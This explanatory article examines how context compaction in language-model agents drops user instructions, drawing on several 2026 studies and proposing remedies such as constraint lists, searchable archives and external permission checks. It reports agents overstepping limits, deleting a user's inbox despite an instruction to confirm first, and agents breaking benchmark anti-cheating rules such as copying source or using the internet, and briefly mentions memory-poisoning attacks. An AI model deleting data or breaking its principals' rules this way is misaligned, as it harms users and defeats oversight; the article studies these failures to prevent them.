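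These results suggest that a model can sort facts by their relevance to a task, and re-sort them when the task changes, without a rule for each case. They are weak evidence about Dennett's problem, because Oka listed the ten candidates in the prompt and asked which were irrelevant. Ten facts are few enough that even R2D1 could have checked them all before the bomb went off. R1 had to think of the bomb unprompted, among everything it knew. A closer test would place the decisive fact somewhere in a long record, set an ordinary task that depends on it, and check whether the model uses the fact without a hint that anything is missing.

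## The working memory of AI agents: what summaries drop

AI agents built on language models have to decide what information to discard when a job runs long. An agent reads files or emails, runs programs and looks at the results, and all of this goes into its context window along with the user's instructions. When the record gets too long for the window, the software around the model has to shorten it, usually by having the model replace it with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The summary is lossy, and the model writes it before anyone knows which details the rest of the job will need.

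### How compaction works

A language model on its own only produces text. A program called a scaffold sends it the record so far, carries out the actions it asks for, and adds the results to the record. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The scaffold counts the tokens in the record. When the total reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the context window, the scaffold asks the model to summarise its work. It then discards the record and starts a new one with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

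Scaffolds differ in which messages they exempt from summarisation. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can keep a set number of messages from the beginning and end of the record word for word and summarise only those in between. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer messages, so a detail that one summary omits can't return unless the agent finds it somewhere else.

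In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summarizing shrank records of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The length of a summary hardly depends on the length of the record. With one model and one set of records, 10,000 tokens became 672, and 100,000 tokens became 857, only about a quarter more.

The closest thing to a distortion criterion here is the wording of the request for a summary. Anthropic's default request is for "anything that would be helpful", such as the state of the work and the next steps. Min and Chen collected 29 such requests from widely used agent systems and found that 18 include the decisions made so far in the list of what to summarize, and 17 include the remaining work. These requests specify kinds of information to keep, but not how bad it would be to lose each kind.

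### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email after telling it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway. By her account, compaction had lost the instruction, though a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. They asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to." When the record passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a short message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

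The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). The sessions combined 20 random starts with five wordings of the follow-up message, so they are not 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

When the user repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be partly because a summary can change the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam.

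### Loss on a task that has not come up yet

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat compaction as a rate-distortion problem. Suppose the agent has a summary Z and later has to answer a question Q, which may be any task that depends on the earlier record. It gives the answer Ŷ when the right answer is Y. The best way of writing summaries minimises

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)], where the size of Z is at most B

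Here ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer and B is the space available. Distortion is therefore the average loss on the later task, like the payoff a person loses by acting on a summary of the weather. But the summariser can't calculate this loss, because neither the question nor the answer is known when it writes the summary.

According to Colaco and Lahjouji, compression methods use a stand-in for the loss they cause. Some methods keep the numbers a model has stored for the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and discard the rest. This favours early tokens, which have had longer to receive attention, and it can discard a token that will matter only for the next question.

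Other methods shorten the text itself by deleting words that a small model could have predicted. Predictable words are usually easy to restore, but the "not" in "Do not take with alcohol" is also predictable, and deleting it reverses the instruction. Written summaries usually rely on a language model's judgement of what is important. This is more flexible, but any mistake in that judgement becomes part of the record the model works from.

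### The price of not knowing the question

Colaco and Lahjouji also calculate how much capacity is lost when a summariser isn't given the question. They argue that a summariser given the question can use all B bits for the answer, while one without it effectively has about B − H(Q) bits per question. They call H(Q), the entropy of the question, "the precise price of not knowing the query."

The earlier example of twelve 10-bit facts contradicts this. If all twelve questions are equally likely, H(Q) is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, so 13.6 bits should be enough for a summariser that isn't told which question will come. But exact answers require 120 bits, which is 110 more than if it were told.

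Telling the summariser which question is coming would take 3.6 bits. With 1,000 facts, this figure, H(Q), rises only to about 10 bits, but the extra storage needed when the summariser doesn't know the question rises to 9,990 bits.

The formula also fails when the budget is fixed. It gives a 60-bit summary an effective 56 bits for each question, far more than the 10 bits an answer requires. But a summary that stores six of the facts in full can answer only half the questions.

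Colaco and Lahjouji's lower limit on the error rate, which they derive from Fano's inequality, is valid but weak in this case. It reaches zero when the summary has 9 bits, although most of the twelve answers will be wrong with any summary that short. This doesn't undermine their main argument that a summariser is at a disadvantage when it doesn't know the question, because the disadvantage is much larger than they calculate.

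### Repeated summaries and a searchable archive

Colaco and Lahjouji ran a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough for an ordinary graphics card. An agent read a long document in pieces and compacted its memory at intervals. Twelve facts were spread through the document. In one version, each new summary overwrote the old memory. In the other, the agent kept every piece in an archive and retrieved the relevant one when asked a question. At the end, the researchers asked the agent for all twelve facts.

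With the archive, the agent recalled about 95% of the facts no matter how often it compacted. With repeated summaries, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and it recalled the least when it compacted most often.

Colaco and Lahjouji predicted that errors would grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions, because each summary inherits the mistakes of the one before. If so, each compaction should add more loss than the last. Losses can compound without accelerating, though. If each compaction dropped a fifth of the remaining facts, the total loss would be 20%, then 36%, then 49%, so each step would add less than the last. The published range doesn't establish faster-than-linear growth. They describe the summaries as losing roughly half the facts at every frequency, which sounds more like a large early loss than an accelerating one.

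The comparison also favored the archive. The archive kept the whole document, so the two methods used different amounts of storage, even if the agent had a similar amount of text in front of it when answering. The agent could also tell from each question what to look for. Yue's agent had no such cue, because nobody asked it whether it was allowed to delete emails.

### Good scores with missing rules

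Salle and colleagues studied compaction in much larger models and on jobs that take hours. They tested four models in one scaffold, OpenCode: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.3-Codex has a context window of 400,000 tokens, and the others have about a million. Gemini's record grew so slowly that it rarely needed compaction, so its results provide little evidence of compaction's effect.

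The agents worked on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, they must reproduce the experiments in a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, they must rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, they have ten hours to improve a small language model by further training. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and two runs per task and setting, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

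The first experiment varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its record about 15 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times; at the highest, each did so at most twice. Both models' scores hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

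They then compared five ways of compacting at the lowest threshold. In the default, the agent's model wrote its own summary. The alternatives were to clear old tool outputs as well, save the full record to a file before summarising, delete the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, and have Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, write the summary. The table gives the effects on PaperBench.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
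|---|---|---|---|
| Model summarises its own work | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool outputs cleared as well | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Full record saved to a file | Little change | Little change | About 0.24 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted first | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Smaller model writes the summary | Little change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No alternative clearly beat the default on any benchmark. But a method that didn't hurt one model's performance could considerably reduce another's, so an engineer can't assume that a summariser tested on one model will work as well with others.

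The researchers also used ProgramBench to check which instructions remained after compaction. Its first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The scaffold explicitly requested that summaries include constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Another language model judged which rules were missing, and its judgements agreed well with a person's on a sample of 110 summaries.

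Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a tenth summary, so some of the increase in omissions over a run may reflect which models were still writing summaries.

### What disappears from real sessions

People keep adding instructions as they work with an agent, whereas benchmarks give them all at once, so Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and to check whether each was still in the next summary.

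The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven. They omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what the agent should build, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. A second judge from a different model family found more losses overall, 24.5% compared with 19%, but feature requirements were again omitted least often.

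Salle and colleagues suggest that summarisers keep what the agent needs to continue the task. To keep building a program, an agent must know what the program should do. It can forget that it should ask before changing the database and still keep building, but it needs that rule to do the work correctly.

They also call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, nobody interrupts with new instructions, and the agent's work stays on disk. If a summary omits how far the agent has got, the agent can check its files. A prohibition usually leaves no such trace, since an untouched file looks the same whether the user protected it or the agent had no reason to edit it. Like the password in the earlier example, the prohibition exists in only one place.

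This explains why scores can stay the same while summaries lose rules. It may also explain why saving the full record to a file did not help. The agents could already recover most of what affected the score from their own work. An agent would also have to suspect that a rule was missing before it could recover it, and a fluent summary gives no sign of the loss, just as a wrong digit from a copier can look clean. Salle and colleagues don't report how often the agents opened the saved file, so the results can't separate these explanations.

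### Did missing rules lead to cheating?

Salle and colleagues warn against blaming compaction for the cheating they saw on ProgramBench. They write that the cheating began before the first compaction, and that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary. Their appendix supports this timing only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations. GPT-5.4 did so in only one of 11 such runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of 10. Those two models mostly broke a rule after a summary had omitted it.

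This doesn't prove that the omission caused the violation, because the two models' summaries omitted most rules nearly every time. A fairer test compares violations after summaries with and without a given rule. Salle and colleagues excluded runs that had already involved cheating and found that agents broke 0.6% of the omitted rules before the next compaction, compared with 0.3% of the retained ones. With only 26 violations in all, the difference could easily be chance.

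The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had omitted (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. The inbox experiment provides stronger evidence of harm, perhaps because the agent had the means and an obvious occasion to break the rule right after compaction. On ProgramBench, an agent may go through many compactions without any reason to use the internet.

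### Side constraints in long records

Wang and colleagues use the term side constraint for an instruction such as "show me the draft before sending anything". It governs how the agent works, still applies on later turns, and could be removed without changing the goal of the task. They wrote 15 such constraints and inserted them into long records of chats, tool use and web research. After compacting each record, they had a language model check whether the constraint was still there.

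On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini, using the summary request from OpenClaw, kept 98% of the constraints in the web research records but 6.7% of those in the chats. Two cruder methods, keeping only the last five turns and deleting individual tokens, preserved almost none.

A constraint's position and wording also affected whether it survived. With gpt-oss-120b and the OpenClaw request, summaries kept 36% of constraints at the start of a tool-use record, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Calling the instruction an important constraint or repeating it helped somewhat, but neither guaranteed that it would survive.

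Wang and colleagues made each chat record by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction in the first one as expired, even though it began "For the rest of this session". They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, each within the record of an agent working on that problem. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

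This is much worse than the 81% that Salle and colleagues found, but the studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements. Summaries usually keep these, and Wang and colleagues would mostly count them as part of the task. Wang and colleagues also mainly used smaller open-weight models. Both studies found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

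Wang and colleagues also measured what happens without any compaction. They placed a constraint at the start of a 100,000-token tool-use record and later gave the model two possible responses, only one of which followed it. Nothing in the prompt pointed back to the constraint, so this is close to the test missing from Oka's city-guide questions. The model chose the compliant response 65% of the time, compared with 46% when the record contained no constraint. When the constraint came right after a summary, just before the question, the figure was about 98%, so this placement was much more effective than keeping the whole record.

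### What summaries add

Besides omitting information, summaries can add entries that have no source. Min and Chen studied 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in OpenClaw's format while working on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They used an automatic judge to check whether each entry had a source in the app outputs or the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers, 67.7% of those listing things still to do, and 86.1% of those listing requests from the user. Because the judge tended to be too strict, Min and Chen treat these shares as upper limits.

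An entry without a source isn't necessarily wrong, since it may be a plan. But the agent reads plans alongside established facts and can't tell them apart. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the friend the list of movies, and the agent sent every title, including some the friend had not asked for.

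Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 of those the entry had changed the meaning of one of the user's constraints. Some of these runs might have failed even without compaction, because an agent can also misread the original instruction. But on a separate set of 168 tasks, the agent solved 84.1% with its full history and 76.8% with summaries, so compaction appeared to do some harm there.

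Their remedy is to delete entries that have no source before the agent sees the summary. Depending on the model and benchmark, this raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%. The filter only deletes, so it can't restore a lost rule. It also doesn't accept the user's original request as a source, because the scaffold in these tests kept that request word for word. With a scaffold that discards the request, the filter could remove the last remaining statement of a rule.

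### Keeping instructions word for word

The most direct remedy is to exempt the user's instructions from compression. Keeping them in full often takes little space. The tool-use records that Wang and colleagues studied contained an average of nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, and the web research records contained one. Most of the rest was output from tools and the model's own work. Exempting user messages is harder in chats, where a record of the same length contained about 257 of them.

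Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more selective method, in which a small language model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any side constraint to a separate list as a single sentence. The scaffold attaches the list to every summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in all three kinds of record, and models obeyed them in 93 to 96% of the tests. Merely asking the summariser to preserve every constraint raised the share that survived in the chats from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

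This is a strong result for explicit instructions, but the test constraints were easy to recognise. The small model is instructed to ignore anything that might apply only to the current task, so it could miss a constraint such as "careful with the 2019 folder". It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a warning in a file that the agent opened. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the procedure adds constraints to the list but has no step for removing one that the user later withdraws.

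Keeping an instruction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either, as the 13 inbox sessions with a repeated instruction showed. For actions that can't be undone, enforcing the rule outside the model is safer. If the email program blocks any deletion the owner hasn't approved, the rule holds even when the summary omits it. This works for rules that someone has foreseen and can express as a permission, such as limits on deleting or sending, but not for a request to keep explanations simple.

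### Archives that the agent can search

Colaco and Lahjouji's main recommendation is never to permanently discard information that the system can't easily recover. Disk space costs far less than space in a context window, so a scaffold can save the full record and give the agent only a summary and a way to search that record. Because the agent can look up what the summary left out, nobody has to decide in advance what will never matter, only what the agent should have in view.

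An archive works best when something prompts the agent to search it. In Colaco and Lahjouji's experiment each question prompted a search, while in the tests by Salle and colleagues the agent had to think of searching on its own. A scaffold could trigger the search, for example by looking in the archive for instructions about email whenever the agent is about to delete any. Somebody then has to choose which actions trigger a search and what to search for, and Dennett's robots failed at a version of this problem, deciding what is relevant.

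Keeping everything also has risks. Colaco and Lahjouji describe attacks in which someone plants a false entry in an agent's long-term memory, and a later search retrieves it as if it were genuine. An archive can help people trace and undo such damage, but it also stores the false entry permanently.

### Training the summariser on task success

Developers can train a model to write good summaries instead of describing a good summary in words. The agent works on many tasks using its own summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of summaries that lead to success more likely. CompactionRL and RECAP take this approach, and Cursor, a maker of programming tools, includes summarising in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model. This training optimises the loss itself instead of stand-ins for it, at least on the training tasks. It resembles the information bottleneck, with success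 on those tasks as the relevance variable.

The summariser then learns to keep only what improves the reward. Suppose developers trained it on ProgramBench and rewarded only the number of tests the finished program passed. The rule against using the internet doesn't help the program pass, so training would not teach the summariser to keep it. An agent without the rule might score higher by downloading the original source code. MuZero likewise learned to ignore any part of the screen that did not affect its reward.

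Developers can give a score of zero to any run that breaks a rule. Salle and colleagues' original scores for their ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs ignored violations, and the average stayed flat as compactions accumulated. When they rescored the runs with this penalty, the average fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. Compaction may not be the cause, because longer runs tend to have both more compactions and more chances to break a rule.

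Even this may not protect a rule that seldom matters. Suppose an instruction affects one session in 200, and leaving it out of the summary makes room for details that raise the success rate in the other sessions by one percentage point. If the agent then fails every session where the instruction matters, those failures lower the average success rate by at most half a point, which is less than the gain of almost one point from the other sessions. Training will therefore still favour leaving the instruction out. To prevent this, the developers would have to make the penalty for a violation much larger than the reward for an ordinary success. They would also need training tasks in which the rule matters and a way to detect when the agent has broken it.
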